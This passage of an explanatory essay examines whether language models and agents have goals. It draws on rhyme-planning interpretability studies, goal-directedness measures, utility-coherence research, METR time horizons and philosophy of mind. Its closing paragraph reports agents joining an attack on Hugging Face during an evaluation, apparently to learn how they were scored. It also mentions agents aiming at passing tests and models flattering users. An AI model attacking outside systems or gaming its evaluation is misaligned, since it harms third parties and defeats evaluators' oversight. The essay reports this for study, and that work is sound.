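Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the rest of the second line had been written to set up the rhyme, the model should choose a rhyming word more often than chance, even without the first line. Every model tested did so. They conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan ahead.

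In most of these models, the intervention worked best on the rhyming word itself. This is weaker evidence of planning than the changes in the middle of the line, because changing the vector for "wing" could change the rhyme even if the model didn't use the word until the end of its own line. Some of the mid-line changes could still come from associations between words such as "night" and "bright", which share a subject as well as a sound.

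Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the rhyming word and the line break separately in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the vector there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B then produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and a stricter test traced most of the effect to five attention heads. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, so these models did not use the information the probe had found. Changing the vector for the rhyming word did change their rhymes, which suggests that they use that word directly when they produce the rhyme.

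The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The test measured only how the line ended, so Qwen and Llama may prepare for the rhyme in some other way. Still, planning at the line break is not universal among large models.

When the interventions succeed, they identify a goal in the sense of an internal state that selects actions by their result. But this goal is a single word and lasts for only one line. Nobody has traced a comparable state through the hundreds of steps an agent may take to repair a website, so most evidence about longer tasks comes from behaviour.

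### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Their example is a mouse in a corridor with cheese at one end, which is equally likely to be the left or the right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To find out how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this, one first needs a prediction for a mouse that has the goal but may pursue it badly. If U(a) is the value of action a for the goal, the predicted probability of the action is

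q(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b))

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real behaviour best and compares the result with random guessing among n actions:

goal-directedness = average of log q(a) − log(1/n)

Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction for this mouse gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, so the score is

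0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

using natural logarithms. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues score a sequence of decisions by adding up the scores for each decision. In a test on a simulated agent crossing a small grid, the agent's score fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still acted optimally. If most routes lead to the target, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

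The score depends heavily on which goals the researcher considers. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for getting cheese but 0.69 for turning left. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a language model's score for producing its own text would be similarly uninformative, because any sufficiently predictable behaviour looks goal-directed if the goal is the behaviour itself. To study the hotel's agent, a researcher would instead have to measure something that its text affects, such as the price guests pay. The calculation also requires trying other behaviours in the same environment, which is hard outside simple simulations.

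A goal may also predict behaviour only in the situations tested. If the cheese has always been beside a lamp, a mouse that goes to the lamp will look as if it wants cheese. Moving the lamp away from the cheese would show which one the mouse is after. Similarly, fixing the website but leaving its tests broken would show whether the hotel's agent is working towards the right price or towards passing the tests.

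### Using the ability a model has

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want the cheese badly and still go the wrong way. Success at a task depends on ability as well as on effort, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

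In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, which are each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement contains a random error, so an accurate estimate requires several. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, and that its towers actually average 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random towers out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its limited ability.

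The researchers first tested how well each model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of a block. They then gave it the whole tower task and simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured as well as it did in the first test. All eight models, from 2025 or earlier, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

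Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Roughly the same models scored well on each of the four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something more general than skill at one kind of puzzle. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

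A low score may not mean that a model lacks goals, because it may also be pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

Measures like these also work only if researchers judge a model's abilities correctly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore adds probes that read an agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for the next several steps. An agent that walks into a wall may be heading sensibly for its target if it believes there is a door there.

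### Are a model's preferences coherent?

A single task cannot reveal a preference that persists across situations. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text. They then fitted a formula that gives every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

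Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If x is worth 1 more than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fits well only if choices are consistent. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no ranking can explain her choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made fewer circular choices like these and that the formula predicted their choices better. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued people's lives differently depending on their country.

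Consistency of this kind is weaker evidence of values than it may appear. A program that always picked the description with more pleasant words would never produce a cycle of preferences, but it would not care about the outcomes. The answers also concern imaginary choices, and a model may say it prefers one outcome but do nothing to bring it about when it acts as an agent.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' stated preferences often change with the format of the question. They also revisited the comparison of lives in different countries, which had originally required the model to choose one side. When they added the option of valuing both equally, the model usually chose it. The apparent ranking of countries therefore depended largely on the absence of that option.

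Despite these findings, assistants plainly have some stable tendencies from post-training, such as politeness. But a preference that disappears when a researcher adds a third answer is a poor guide to what a model would do in a new situation. Researchers would get better evidence by giving agents real opportunities to bring about different outcomes and varying the wording, the order of the options and the effort or sacrifice each action requires.

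### Agents on long tasks

The hotel's agent might need hours of work to find its mistake, with many failed attempts on the way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that agents can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the person needs, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, with a horizon of 320 minutes and b = 1, a model would complete an 80-minute task 80% of the time.

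In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

METR measures an agent's time horizon by how long a person would need for the tasks, not by how long the agent works. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon also does not measure performance on tasks unlike those in the test, such as tasks whose results can't be checked automatically.

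Long tasks are relevant to goals because so much can go wrong that a fixed routine would rarely complete them. An agent that does complete them must respond to errors in ways that bring it back towards the result. However, a time horizon combines a model's ability with its use of that ability, which Everitt and colleagues separate. Horizons could grow because models have become better programmers, even if they pursue their instructions no more fully than before.

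### Behaviour or internal states?

Philosophers disagree about what such evidence could establish. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson argued that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. On this view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske argued that a desire has to be an internal state that represents what the system wants and plays the right part in causing its actions.

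Imagine two agents that repair websites equally well in every situation. One represents the correct price and chooses edits that bring the website closer to it. The other, like Blockhead, has a stored response for every possible state of the code. Under a simple form of interpretationism, both agents have the same goal, whereas a representationalist would attribute it only to the first. A representationalist would therefore consider the rhyme experiments the right kind of evidence, and a time horizon at most a reason to look inside the model.

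In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply both views to language models. They think the evidence that models represent the world is strong, but the evidence about dispositions to act is inconclusive.

One objection is that producing text may not count as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires, and that some language models control robot arms. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An older version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the recipient. This could reflect a plan based on what the other player will accept, but the earlier round may also have made generous offers more likely by association.

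They regard instability as the most serious problem, because if a small change to a prompt produces very different behaviour, no single goal explains what the model does. Coding agents add further difficulties, since they usually start each session without memories of earlier ones, and their behaviour reflects pretraining, later training and several layers of instructions that may conflict.

One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. On this view, a model can have the goal of winning at chess in one conversation and lack that goal while writing a poem in another. This fits cases in which behaviour is consistent within a conversation. It doesn't require memory between conversations, since a person who can no longer form lasting memories may still want to finish her lunch.

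Another response is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. This is harder to test, because almost any answer can be described as an attempt to please somebody. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to specify in advance what pleases a particular user and then change it. For example, a model with this goal should stop flattering a user who dislikes flattery.

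Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for representationalists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a language model, which nobody can do with a person. But they would still have to show that an agent uses its representation of the correct price to choose an edit.

### The user, the program and the model

One can also accept that an agent's behaviour is goal-directed but deny that the goal belongs to the language model. On this view, the hotel wants its website repaired, and the model only supplies text. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the model and its harness together as the agent, and Lin likewise observes that the whole loop can work as a decision-making controller.

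On this view, the agent's goal may persist for hours only because the harness keeps putting the hotel's request back into the prompt. But people rely on reminders too, and a shopper with a list still has to find another shop when the first is closed. If the harness only carries out commands and returns the results, the model makes the equivalent choices for the agent. Researchers could test how much the model and the harness each contribute by changing the request halfway through a task or running the same model in a much simpler harness.

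An agent can also pursue a goal that a user gave it, choosing the means itself. A removal worker, for example, carries a piano upstairs because a customer wants it there, but he decides to turn it on its side when it gets stuck in the doorway.

Users' goals explain an agent's behaviour least well when it does something nobody asked for. In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation that July, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation scored their work. Training that rewards high scores could produce such an aim, but the incident alone does not show whether the agents had a lasting preference for high scores or would have behaved differently in another setting.
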